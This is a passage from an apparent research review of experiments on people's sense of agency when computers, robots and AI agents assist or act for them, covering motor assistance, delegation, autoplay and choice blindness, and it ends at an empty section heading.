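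After each trial, participants estimated this delay. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell with every increase in automation, and the estimated delays grew longer, which Berberian and colleagues interpret as a gradual loss of agency. In three of the four conditions, participants pressed the same button at the start of the delay, but automating the earlier steps still changed their estimates.

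The time estimates are difficult to interpret. The experiment had no baseline condition, and under full automation participants timed the delay from a light and a sound instead of from their own key press. Automation also made no significant difference at 750 ms, the shortest delay, where most earlier research suggests binding should be strongest. People who have just chosen and entered a heading may also attend less to the passing of time. The ratings are easier to interpret, but participants could see which steps they had performed and may have been reporting that fact as much as a feeling.

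More recent experiments have used swarm interfaces, in which many small robots act as moving parts of a user interface. Jobert, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Robotic Modular Interface Assistance Type on Sense of Agency*, compared nine levels of assistance that differed in how autonomous the system was and how the robots coordinated their movements. Users' sense of agency was weaker when the system was more autonomous.

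*Swarm UIs* (Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the level of assistance, task difficulty and the predictability of the robots. More assistance again reduced the sense of agency, by a similar amount on easy and difficult tasks. Predictability made a difference only with the techniques that gave the least help. This is some evidence against the idea, suggested by the comparator model, that users will feel in control of strong assistance once they can predict what it will do.

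### Experiments in which felt control rose

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a dot into a square in one corner of a screen. The dot moved at a constant speed, and the left and right keys turned it. It responded 100, 400 or 700 ms after each key press, and longer delays made steering harder. In half of the trials, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square, the computer ignored any key press that would have turned it further away. The researchers did not tell participants about this help, but warned them that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 9 how much the dot had been under their control.

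In the assisted trials, the computer ignored 31.5% of key presses at a delay of 100 ms, 43.5% at 400 ms and 50.4% at 700 ms. At 400 and 700 ms, participants nevertheless reported more control with the assistance than without it, and they reached the square sooner. At 100 ms, the assistance had no significant effect on the control ratings or the time taken. Only one participant noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot moved toward the square.

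Wen and colleagues say that the help reduced participants' actual control by about 42%, the average share of key presses that the computer ignored. But actual control depends on what would have happened if a participant had wanted to go somewhere else. Once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, participants could not turn it towards another corner. They could only leave the keys alone until the dot had passed the square, and then steer again. The help therefore reduced actual control, but the percentage of ignored key presses doesn't measure by how much.

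This kind of help is also unusually easy to mistake for one's own work. The computer blocked some turns but never added any, so the participant had asked for every turn the dot made.

Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) told participants that a computer was assisting them, to test whether knowing this would lead them to give it the credit. Participants' felt control still rose, according to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021).

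Ueda and colleagues then examined how much help people could receive before they felt less in control. In each of two experiments, 30 people used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. The researchers did not tell them that the computer was reducing the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage. This is the robot arm's blending rule applied to positions instead of velocities, with the percentage as α. If a participant is 100 pixels off centre, the cursor appears 67 pixels off at 33% automation and 10 pixels off at 90%. The share of the participant's movement that reaches the screen is 1 − α, so their influence declines steadily as automation increases.

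Participants' ratings of how much control they felt, on a scale from 1 to 7, followed a different pattern. The ratings were significantly higher at 33% automation than when participants steered alone. They did not differ significantly from steering alone at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, and were lower at 95% and 100%.

Ueda and colleagues summarise this as the sense of agency growing with automation and beginning to decline above 90%. Only the 33% condition provides evidence of growth, and differences that were not significant may still exist. Even so, the experiment detected no loss of felt control at 90% automation, where the computer had removed nine-tenths of participants' influence on the cursor.

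### Pushing the user's hand

Some assistance, such as an exoskeleton or a rehabilitation robot, acts on the body. Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, asked 22 people to move a motorised handle to whichever of three targets lit up. In one block of trials, the handle briefly pushed towards the correct target with a force of up to 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. In another, it pushed towards a wrong target, and in another it did not push. A cursor on the screen followed the handle after a delay of 300, 500 or 700 ms. Participants estimated the delay after each trial and rated their agreement with four statements about control after each block.

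On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated their felt control at an average of 0.76 with no push, 0.68 with a correct push and 0.56 with a wrong one. Endo and colleagues write that participants felt "stronger agency" when the help was appropriate, but this is true only in comparison with the wrong push, and that difference was not statistically significant. The correct push did not raise felt control compared with no push. It also didn't make the movements faster, so participants had little improvement to take credit for.

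The conditions ranked differently on the time estimates. Participants underestimated the delay by about 78 ms with a correct push, 56 ms with no push and 47 ms with a wrong one. But the push had no significant overall effect on the estimates, and its effect varied with the length of the delay, so these figures are not firm evidence that people felt most in control when they received correct help.

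Stronger guidance can reduce users' sense of control much more. *SoftNash* (2025) tested virtual fixtures, which are forces that software generates to guide a person's hand. On the Sense of Agency Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, the average score was 2.05 with conventional fixtures and 6.37 with no help. The study also tested a controller with adjustable softness, which determines how far it gives way to the user. The average score was 3.68 at a softness of 1 and 5.39 at 2. It changed little between 2 and 5, and reached 6.18 at 8.

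Participants found the task most demanding with no guidance or very soft guidance, and least demanding at a softness of about 1 to 2. Very soft guidance also made them less accurate. A softness of 2 therefore restored most of the felt control while keeping the benefits of the guidance, although people still felt less in control than when they worked alone.

### Possible explanations

These experiments differ in several ways at once.

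| Experiment | Task | Did the help improve results? | Did participants know about it? | Measure | Felt control with more help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle and colleagues | Pointing with a mouse | It made targets easier to hit | Yes | Binding | Survived mild help, fell with more |
| Berberian and colleagues | Separate steps | Not reported | Yes | Ratings and time estimates | Fell |
| Wen and colleagues | Continuous steering | Yes, at longer delays | One person noticed | Ratings | Rose at longer delays |
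| Inoue and colleagues | Continuous control | Yes | Yes | Ratings | Rose |
| Ueda and colleagues | Continuous tracking | Yes | The researchers did not tell them | Ratings | Rose at 33%, fell at 95% and above |
| Endo and colleagues | Single reaches | No faster | They could feel the push | Ratings and time estimates | No rise in ratings |
| *SoftNash* | Guided hand movement | More accurate than with very soft help | They could feel the force | Ratings | Fell |

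Better performance probably explains much of the increase in felt control. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the help raised ratings of control only at the delays where it also saved time. In their statistical model, better performance accounted for the whole effect of the help. But they acknowledge that the model can't establish that better performance caused the higher ratings, because the experiment measured both as outcomes.

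Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, separated the effect of success from that of skill. Participants guided a dot around obstacles to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. The target's colour when the dot arrived determined whether they succeeded. People reported more control when they succeeded, although they had done almost the same thing when they failed.

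In one of Ueda and colleagues' conditions, the computer increased participants' errors by 66%, so moving the hand away from the centre had a larger effect on the cursor than usual. Participants had more influence over the cursor in this sense, but they performed worse and felt less in control.

Success may also affect binding. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan in which people aimed at targets with a joystick. Binding weakened as the computer took over more of the movement, but only when they missed the target.

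*Fluidic Body* (2026) found a link between users' sense of control and efficiency when people steered a swarm of robots with one hand. A new controller let users think about where the whole swarm was going instead of managing individual robots. It increased their sense of control only on the most complex of three tasks, which was also where it improved efficiency.

But performance can't fully explain people's sense of control. Ueda and colleagues' participants thought they performed best under full automation, but felt least in control. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people with help at a 400 ms delay did about as well as people without help at 100 ms, but they reported less control. If performance were decisive, assistance should also reduce the sense of control less on difficult tasks, where it can help more, but Jobert and colleagues found no such difference in 2026. In Collier and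 colleagues' study of a robot arm, more automation improved performance but lowered the sense of agency.

The results may also depend on how much the user still has to do. Wen and colleagues' participants steered throughout each trial, and Ueda and colleagues made the cursor disappear if a participant stopped moving it for more than a second. In the flight simulator, by contrast, the computer took over whole steps, starting with the choice of heading. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, describe an experiment in which people felt more in control when they had more actions to choose from, which suggests that losing the choice may itself reduce the sense of control. But staying active was not enough to preserve that sense in Ueda and colleagues' experiment, where participants' ratings fell under full automation even though they kept moving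 the joystick.

Knowing about the assistance seems to matter less than we might expect. In Inoue and colleagues' experiment, participants' sense of control rose even though they knew they were being helped. Wen and colleagues also describe a computer game by Metcalfe and Greene that sometimes counted near misses as hits. Players' sense of control rose and fell with their scores, even when they knew that the improvement was largely not their own doing. These results count against Wegner's theory, which predicts that people feel less control when they know something else contributed to the outcome. They fit the ideomotor model better, because the outcome still matched the person's goal.

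People can know that a computer is helping without knowing which movements it has changed. If a dot responds almost half a second late, it is hard to tell which key press had no effect. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, observe that earlier experiments found increases in felt control when results came long after actions. A push on the hand is much easier to detect as it happens, which may be why forces did not raise felt control even when they helped. Wegner's theory may therefore still hold for corrections that people notice as they happen.

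Finally, the choice of measure could account for part of the conflict. Coyle and colleagues measured binding, while Wen and colleagues and Ueda and colleagues relied on ratings. But ratings also fell in the flight simulator and with virtual fixtures, so the conflict would remain even without the binding results. Berberian and colleagues report that their two measures, time estimates and ratings, agreed closely, with an average correlation of −0.84. However, each participant's correlation came from only four pairs of values, one for each level of automation. Any two measures that changed steadily with automation would have correlated strongly.

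Ratings can exaggerate a decline in the sense of control. Wen, Kuroki and Asama warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (2019) that participants who notice several conditions tend to rate them differently even if they felt equally in control in all of them. This tendency could have steepened the decline in the flight simulator, where the four blocks were obviously different. It is less likely to have produced the increase in Wen and colleagues' 2015 experiment, because almost nobody noticed that some trials were different.

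A combination of several of these factors fits the results best. Felt control seems to rise when help removes mistakes that people find hard to avoid, keeps them involved and does not noticeably work against them. It seems to fall when help makes people's choices for them, pushes against their hand or does so much that they can't believe the result is their own. This is a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varied all the factors separately.

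### Feeling in control without having control

Nakashima and Kumada tested an extreme case, in which people had no influence on the result. They asked 24 people to press a key to brake a moving circle so that it stopped near a goal. They told participants that the circle would often stop on its own, whatever they did, which happened in 86% of trials. In half of these automatic trials, the circle flashed white when the participant pressed the key, but the flash was unrelated to where the circle stopped.

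Participants rated from 0 to 10 the degree to which they had stopped the circle themselves. In the automatic trials, ratings averaged 5.82 without the flash and 6.08 with it. Flashes at random moments lowered the ratings from 5.91 to 5.54, so the effect did not come just from drawing attention to the circle. In a second experiment with 24 new participants, a white square that appeared above the circle when they pressed the key did not raise the ratings, so the response had to come from the object they were trying to control.

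The flash made only a small difference, but the ratings were high even without it. When the key actually controlled the brake, the average rating in the same block was 6.80, only about one point higher than when the key did nothing. Participants did not know which trials were automatic, and the circle slowed gradually near the goal in both kinds of trial, so they could easily have mistaken the computer's stop for their own.

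Nakashima and Kumada, like Ueda and colleagues, hope to use such effects to address the out-of-the-loop problem, in which operators of an automated system struggle to take over when it fails. Ueda and colleagues suggest that operators may keep their sense of agency by controlling a small part of a machine's operation while the automation controls the rest.

Neither experiment tested whether people who felt more in control were better at taking over, and Ueda and colleagues' recordings give some reason to doubt that they would be. As automation increased, participants' own joystick movements strayed further from the target, perhaps because they could no longer see their mistakes in the cursor's movement. If the automation had failed at 90%, the cursor would have jumped to wherever the participant was steering. A driver or pilot in that position might feel in control until the automation failed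 and they had to take over.

Pagliari and colleagues accept that creating illusions of control raises ethical questions, but argue that we should weigh these against the benefit of keeping operators engaged. To do so, we would need to know whether the illusion keeps operators ready to act or only makes them feel ready.

### Goals that the computer already knows

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers set the goal and built it into the program, so the computer never had to infer what anyone wanted. This hides the main drawback of losing actual control, which is that the computer may do something the person doesn't want. A participant who wants to keep the cursor at the centre of the bar is usually happy for the computer to move it there.

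If a participant in Ueda and colleagues' experiment had wanted to follow the left edge of the bar instead, 300 pixels from the centre, they could have done so at 33% automation by aiming about 450 pixels left of the centre (300/0.67). At 90%, they would have had to aim 3,000 pixels left, which is more than the width of the screen. Participants had no reason to try this, so their ratings could not reflect this loss of control.

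The condition most like a mistaken inference is the one in which Endo and colleagues' handle pushed the wrong way, and it received the lowest ratings in their experiment. But the handle did this on every trial in the block, so participants could prepare for it. A system that infers intent is more likely to be right many times in a row and then fail when the user wants something unusual. To study such failures, researchers would have to let participants choose their own goals and hide those goals from the computer.

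The experiments were also short. Wen and colleagues' sessions lasted about 30 minutes and Ueda and colleagues' about 20, and each participant in the flight simulator completed only 36 trials. Over months of use, people might learn to predict the help and feel more in control of it, or they might discover what it prevents them from doing. Ueda and colleagues also suggest that practice with an automated tool may overwrite the skill a person had before.

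Most participants were young and healthy, and Ueda and colleagues used a pegboard test to confirm that theirs had normal hand-eye coordination. People with a tremor or paralysis may judge their control differently. They also have more to gain from the assistance and may find it harder to overcome a push in the wrong direction.

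## Laboratory experiments on delegated and anticipated decisions

In most of the experiments on assisted movement, people kept steering while the computer helped. Someone who asks a voice assistant for a song, however, gives one instruction and leaves the rest to the machine. When a phone starts the song unasked, the user gives no instruction at all. Psychologists have built small laboratory versions of both situations. In these experiments, people's sense of control depended a good deal on how specific their instruction was and on who started the action.

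### Giving an instruction

Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, studied instructions between people. They tested 28 volunteers in pairs, who took turns as leader and follower. The leader pressed a key, which produced a tone, and the follower pressed another key on hearing it. Both the delay before the tone and the follower's reaction time seemed shorter to people when they led than when they followed. Leaders therefore showed binding for another person's response to them. But in a second experiment, where the follower's key press also produced a tone, leaders showed no binding for that tone.

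Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. In the first of their two online experiments, 36 people pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. In one condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Participants underestimated the delay between keypress and beep, judged the delay between beep and voice about correctly, and overestimated the delay between voice and movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to these estimates.

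Participants in the first experiment had little reason to care where the square went, so the second experiment, with 50 people, was a game in which a ghost moved left or right to gain or lose ten points. The voice now responded directly to the key press. After a correction for the length of the delay, participants underestimated the time between key press and voice by about 42 ms. They overestimated the time between voice and movement by about 31 ms, which did not differ significantly from zero. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's response to their key press but not over the final outcome.

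The correction makes this conclusion less secure. The researchers used a regression to remove the effect of the delay's length, then analysed the remaining errors, which by construction average about zero across all trials. If the average error for one delay is negative, the average for the other must be positive. The results therefore show that the first delay seemed shorter relative to the second, but they can't show that binding was absent from the second. The second delay also began with the computer's voice, and nobody estimated the whole time from the key press to the ghost's movement.

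The ratings are clearer. After every 18 trials, participants rated from 0 to 4 how far they had caused the ghost to move. Their ratings were mostly high when they had used an arrow key and mostly low when they had used the space bar. Pressing the space bar also caused the movement in one sense, since the ghost stayed still until then. But participants seem to have answered according to whether they could have sent the ghost the other way, which is close to the definition of actual control. Success doesn't explain the difference, because ratings after the space bar were low whether the ghost gained or lost points.

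Didion and colleagues recommend that designers add friction, small obstacles that make people stop and consider their responsibility for what they tell a computer to do, but neither experiment tested this. Their results suggest that the feeling of agency may be missing even when the user fully determined the result. Giving orders to people may have a similar effect. In *Only giving orders?* (2018), where one participant could order another to give somebody an electric shock, those who gave orders showed weaker binding than those who chose and acted for themselves.

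### A computer that may act first

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, studied people who did not know whether a computer would step in. A circle grew on the screen until the participant pressed the space bar. Participants lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it turned red first. They played some blocks alone and others with "Bobby", a smiling emoji introduced as an artificial partner that could also stop the circle. A program made Bobby stop the circle on 30% of trials, and only once it was large.

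After each trial, participants held down a key to reproduce the delay between a tone and a change in the circle's colour, and rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. A shorter reproduced delay means stronger binding. The analysis covered 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second, which added a condition where Bobby watched but could not act. The averages below come only from trials in which participants stopped the circle themselves.

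| Condition | Control rating, first experiment | Control rating, second experiment | Reproduced interval ÷ real interval, first experiment | Reproduced interval ÷ real interval, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watches | Not tested | 69.7 | Not tested | 0.87 |
| Bobby may act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When Bobby could intervene, ratings fell and binding grew stronger. When Bobby only watched, ratings did not fall significantly. Le and colleagues say that binding, too, strengthened only when Bobby could intervene, but the evidence for this is weaker, because binding with Bobby watching was between the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either.

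They suggest that ratings fell because people had to think about what Bobby might do, which made their own decision harder and spread the responsibility. Binding may have grown because participants had a real choice between acting and leaving it to Bobby. They treat participants' ability to act as constant, since the space bar always worked. But if a player did nothing when alone, the circle was sure to turn red, whereas Bobby might have prevented it. Participants therefore had slightly less actual control over whether it turned red when they played with Bobby, so the lower ratings may have been accurate.

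A system's presentation may also matter. In earlier experiments that Le and colleagues describe, people felt less control when a physical robot could step in, but not when a mechanical pump took the robot's place. An assistant with a name and a face might therefore reduce users' sense of control more than the same software without them, though nobody has shown this with Bobby.

In *Humans progressively feel agency over events triggered before their actions* (Toma, Mattout and colleagues, 2023), the computer usually acted just before the player. The 109 players searched a grid of shapes for a target, pressed the space bar when they found it, then moved the cursor there and clicked as fast as they could. They thought they were racing the computer, but an algorithm predicted the moment of each click from the player's earlier movements and the start of the current one, and made the target explode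 just before it. The explosion came before the click on 86% of trials, by an average of 78 ms.

The computer had always won on those trials, but players said 74% of the time that they had clicked first. They said this less often when the explosion came earlier, and more often as the session went on, even after the researchers accounted for the algorithm's growing accuracy. Toma and colleagues conclude that people can adapt in less than an hour to effects that come before their actions.

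This adaptation was slight, and no comparison group played with explosions that followed the click, so players may simply have grown more confident. Their end-of-block ratings of how often they had won did not rise significantly. The question was also about timing, and 78 ms is easy to miss. At the end of the training, the researchers made the explosion come much earlier, and 83% of players noticed.

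Players kept most of their actual control because they picked the target and started moving towards it before the algorithm acted, but they lost the last moment in which they could change their minds. An email program that sent messages a tenth of a second before the user pressed the button would probably feel normal until the user hesitated before pressing it.

### A system that makes the choice

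In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) varied how often a system that chose for people was right. Participants watched a cloud of dots drift left or right and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. On some trials they chose the arrow, and on others they had to press the one the system chose. The system was worse at the task than they were, about as good, or better. It displayed its confidence on half of the trials. A sound followed each key press, and the study measured binding from 34 people's estimates of the delay.

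Binding was strongest with the least reliable system, at 159 ms, and weakest with the most reliable, at 127 ms. This difference appeared only when the system displayed its confidence. But participants found the most reliable system more useful, giving it an average score of 67, compared with 45 for the least reliable.

Vantrepotte and colleagues argue that people put more mental effort into a task when the help is poor, and that binding reflects this effort. This is more plausible than the idea that binding tracked felt control. When the system did not display its confidence, binding was stronger if the system chose (156 ms) than if the participant did (121 ms), and it would be odd for people to feel more in control of choices they had not made. The sound also followed every key press, right or wrong, so the estimates had little to do with the decision.

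The researchers did not ask participants to rate their sense of control because they worried that doing so would influence participants' later opinions of the system. The experiment therefore supports a claim about acceptance but does not show whether reliability affects felt control. An earlier experiment by the same group did collect these ratings, and participants felt more in control when the system displayed its confidence.

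### Who starts the action

By turning autoplay on or off, researchers can change who starts an action while keeping much else the same. In *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026), 20 people browsed four versions of their own TikTok feeds on a tablet. A browser extension could replace autoplay with a play button for each video, and could interrupt the endless feed with a "load more" button. After 4 to 12 minutes with each version, participants filled in the Sense of Agency Scale.

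The average score was 4.56 with the standard feed and 5.25 when participants had to start each video. The "load more" button alone raised it to 4.75, which was not a significant change, and both changes together gave 5.20. Participants overestimated the length of their sessions by an average of about 200 seconds when they had to start each video, compared with 271 seconds in the standard feed, but these figures varied greatly between people.

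This is fairly good evidence that starting an action oneself raises felt control, but Monge Roffarello and De Luca point out that the play button also added friction. A pause before each video might have been enough to raise felt control. Having people dismiss a notice before each video played automatically would help separate the two explanations.

TikTok's algorithm chose the videos in every version. Participants gained control over whether the next video started, but no new way to influence which video it was. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, measured influence over which videos appear and found it limited. The most effective way to reject a topic was to mark videos "Not Interested", an option that is hard to find in the app. Once accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the topic often dominated the feed again. *Chat with the ’For You’ Algorithm*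 (2025) tested a chatbot that let users say more specifically what they wanted to see. The more their understanding of the algorithm improved, the greater their sense of agency tended to be.

Not everyone wanted to feel more in control. Participants in Monge Roffarello and De Luca's study preferred the "load more" button to the play button, although it improved their scores less, and some said they opened TikTok precisely to be carried along. Users may similarly resist designs that follow Didion and colleagues' advice about friction.

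Other studies suggest that it matters who initiates the help. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, cite research by Adam and colleagues in which people felt more in control when they handed over a task themselves than when the system initiated the handover. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey of 21 people about household robots, a third party's involvement in programming or operating the robot lowered the sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. Being able to program the robot oneself raised it. Owners may therefore still feel in control of a machine that acts alone if it is carrying out their instructions.

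*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people rated an AI's empathy higher when they had asked to talk to an AI, although its messages were no more empathic. These ratings were of the helper, not of users' sense of control, but volunteers who choose to use an assistant may similarly judge it more favourably than people who have it switched on for them.

### Defending a choice one never made

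*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) gives some reason to doubt that users will notice when a system guesses wrongly and acts. In the experiment, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and said which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. On three of the 15 trials, he used a hidden second card to hand them the face they had rejected.

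Participants noticed the swap immediately on 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Even including swaps they mentioned only afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked less alike. They also explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected, while others described the face they had picked. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

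In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the swap with text. Fifty people compared pairs of AI-written answers and explained their preferences. On four trials per person, the next page labeled the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report 91% of the swaps. One person chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

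People might also adopt preferences that a system has wrongly inferred. Suppose a calendar assistant books a meeting for 9 a.m. because the user "prefers mornings", but the user would have picked the afternoon. The user may not have thought about the time at all, and so has no earlier choice to compare with the booking. Accepting it could also change what they want next. Wu cites experiments in which people went on to favour faces they had been tricked into defending, and others in which reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. If the assistant then learned from the user's later bookings, its mistake would start to look like a correct inference.

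But the experiments deceived people about what they had just done. A user who knows that software made the guess has an obvious explanation for a result that looks wrong. The choices were also trivial. In experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed more of the swaps, between a third and a half. A direct test would ask people to record what they wanted, have the system act on a wrong guess, and vary whether the screen presented the result as their choice or as the system's guess. Neither Johansson and colleagues nor Wu did this, so it remains a hypothesis that the findings extend to inferred preferences.

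A user's silence is poor evidence that a system guessed correctly. In Wu's study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had not reported any swaps later described the trick. Some people had apparently noticed but not bothered to object. A system that treats silence as approval would be wrong about them as well as about the people who were fooled.

### From key presses to real work

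Simple tasks are good for showing that one factor, such as the freedom to choose a direction, affects people's answers. Didion and colleagues could compare ratings when the ghost had done the same thing in both conditions, which an observational study of people using assistants at work could rarely do.

These results are weaker evidence of how large that effect would be in ordinary delegation, where instructions are seldom completely specific. An arrow key determined everything about the ghost's movement that mattered to the player, whereas a request to email a professor about a deadline determines the recipient and purpose but leaves the wording, tone and time of sending to the machine. Users might feel in control of some of these aspects and not others, which a single rating would hide.

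In a study closer to real work, Pochampally and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students used it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internships, plan two days and check an assignment before submission. The agent actually carried out the actions, though with mock documents and a test email account.

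Students trusted the agent least with the email, at 3.10 out of 5, and their wish for it to ask before acting reached 4.65. They were often unhappy when it acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result as successful. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. It could not arise in Didion and colleagues' game, because a ghost that moved in the chosen direction and gained the points did nothing else the player could object to.

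The researchers attribute the students' reaction to an email being visible to others and impossible to take back. This is plausible, but the email was the only task in which the agent contacted anyone, so something else about that task may have caused the reaction. The researchers also measured trust and the wish for approval, which are related to felt control but distinct from it.

Some laboratory methods also do not work for longer tasks. Binding is measured over delays of about a second or less, and there is no comparable interval to estimate when an agent works for ten minutes and takes dozens of steps. Monge Roffarello and De Luca had this problem even with short videos. They used people's estimates of session length instead, which they describe as only an approximation. A single session also cannot show how habits develop. After 45 minutes with an unfamiliar agent, the students wanted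 to approve each email, but people who approve dozens of actions a day may stop reading them.

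## User studies of robots that infer the user's goal

In the laboratory experiments, people moved dots and ghosts, mostly towards goals that the researchers had chosen. In user studies of assistive robots, people move a real robot arm to a real object, which some participants could not reach without the robot. These studies provide good evidence of what people choose when control takes effort, but weaker evidence of why, because most are small, compare systems that differ in several ways, and measure satisfaction or preference instead of the sense of agency.

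### Faster help that people liked less

Much of this research starts from confidence-based blending, in which the robot assists more as it becomes more confident about the user's goal. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) studied what users consider good arbitration, meaning how the user's input is combined with the robot's assistance. The conference version, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, describes an experiment that examined types of arbitration together with the correctness of the robot's guess and the difficulty of the task. They concluded that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

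A robot that waits for a confident prediction of the user's goal may give little help when two objects are close together. In 2015, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell proposed a method that helps the user towards all the candidate goals at once, weighting each by its probability. If three objects are in front of the robot's arm, the arm can move forward before the system has identified which one the user wants. Ten people with experience in robotics picked up objects faster with this method than with ordinary blending, and used the joysticks less.

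Yet participants agreed more strongly that they had felt in control with ordinary blending, and they leaned towards preferring it, though not significantly. One disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. Their ratings of whether the robot had done what they wanted differed less between the methods, so some participants apparently got the right movement without feeling that they had made it. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) counts this among the cases in which assistance left users more dissatisfied.

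*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) had already found a gap between performance and satisfaction in a study of ten people with spinal cord injuries. The participants used a robot arm once a week for three weeks. Most of them could not pick up any of the six test objects by themselves. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One controlled the gripper's position and angle manually, and the other clicked on an object in a camera image and let the arm fetch it, so the automatic mode did not need to infer the goal.

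In a later paper on the study, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) report that the automatic mode took significantly less effort but did not make people more satisfied. On a questionnaire about how the arm affected their competence, adaptability and self-esteem, scored from −3 to +3, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00.

Collier and colleagues cite this result as a sign that users may value manual control, but it is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues report no test of the difference, nobody in the study tried both modes, and the automatic group scored higher on self-esteem. It is safer to conclude that a large saving in effort did not noticeably raise satisfaction. People who needed more clicks were less satisfied, and this correlation was strong in the automatic group (r = −0.90) but weak in the manual group (r =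 −0.30). Kim and colleagues suggest that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a machine's. This explanation is tentative because the study had so few participants, but it would help explain why one bad guess can spoil a user's opinion of a system that is usually right.

### Agency ratings at five levels of assistance

Collier and colleagues measured the sense of agency directly. They recruited 24 people, most of them under 30, through a university research centre. Each participant used the joystick to guide the arm to a small can in five pairs of reaches. Across the five pairs, the second reach covered α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. After each pair, participants said which reach had involved more assistance, or whether the two were equal. They also rated the second reach from 1 to 5 on four statements, such as whether the arm had obeyed them and whether they had caused the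 movement they saw.

Ratings on all four statements fell as α rose, mostly in the middle of the range. They did not differ significantly between α levels of 0 and 0.25, or between 0.75 and 1, but they did between every other pair of levels. Participants could usually detect a difference in α of 0.2, but not one of 0.1.

Higher agency ratings also went with longer, less efficient paths to the can (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off between agency and performance, but the correlation can't establish one. It treats 120 reaches, five from each person, as independent, which overstates its certainty. A higher assistance level (α) also lowers the ratings and, because the software steers in a straight line to the can, shortens the path almost by design. Ratings and path length would therefore be correlated even if participants' sense of control had nothing to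 do with the path. Among reaches with the same α, people who took a shorter path might even have felt more in control.

The trade-off had exceptions. Some reaches at high α were close to the shortest possible path and were still rated above the neutral midpoint on average.

This study had only one possible goal, so its results show what happens when intent inference is perfect. Every correction moved the arm towards the can that the participant wanted, yet participants still felt less in control. A system that sometimes inferred the wrong object would probably reduce their sense of control further.

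### Why felt control fell here but rose in tracking tasks

In Ueda and colleagues' tracking experiment, participants' sense of control rose at 33% automation and showed no significant loss up to 90%. The two studies hardly conflict at low levels of assistance, since Collier and colleagues found no significant loss at α = 0.25. Their results conflict between about 0.5 and 0.9.

One likely reason is that users could see the arm depart from their commands. Collier and colleagues' software changed the direction in which the arm moved, whereas Ueda and colleagues' participants saw only a smaller version of their own error on the screen. Suppose the can is ahead and to the left, at 45 degrees, and the user pushes straight left, planning to go forward afterwards. If the user's and the software's commands are equally strong, the arm's direction will differ from the push by about 11 degrees at α =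 0.25, 23 at 0.5, 34 at 0.75 and 45 at 1. The software has the right goal but takes a different route, and the user can see the difference. Under the comparator model, this mismatch should weaken the feeling of agency.

Participants also knew that the software was helping them. The researchers explained the assistance level with a diagram and repeatedly asked participants to compare levels, which may have encouraged them to base their agency ratings on how much help they had noticed. Ueda and colleagues did not tell their participants about the help. Inoue and colleagues' result suggests that knowing about the help does not by itself lower felt control, but participants in this study could also see what the software was doing.

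The help also improved performance in different ways. In Ueda and colleagues' task, it helped participants keep a cursor on a moving bar, which was difficult and was the aim of the task. With the robot arm, the measured improvement was a shorter path, which participants may not have cared about as long as they reached the can. If so, they had little extra success to take credit for. But Javdani and colleagues' participants recognised that they were faster with the new method and still felt less in control.

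To separate these three factors, researchers could repeat Collier and colleagues' experiment, tell only half of the participants about the help, and give some participants a score that rewards short paths. If the sense of control still fell as much among those who had the score but did not know about the help, the visible departures would be the best explanation.

### When users set the assistance level

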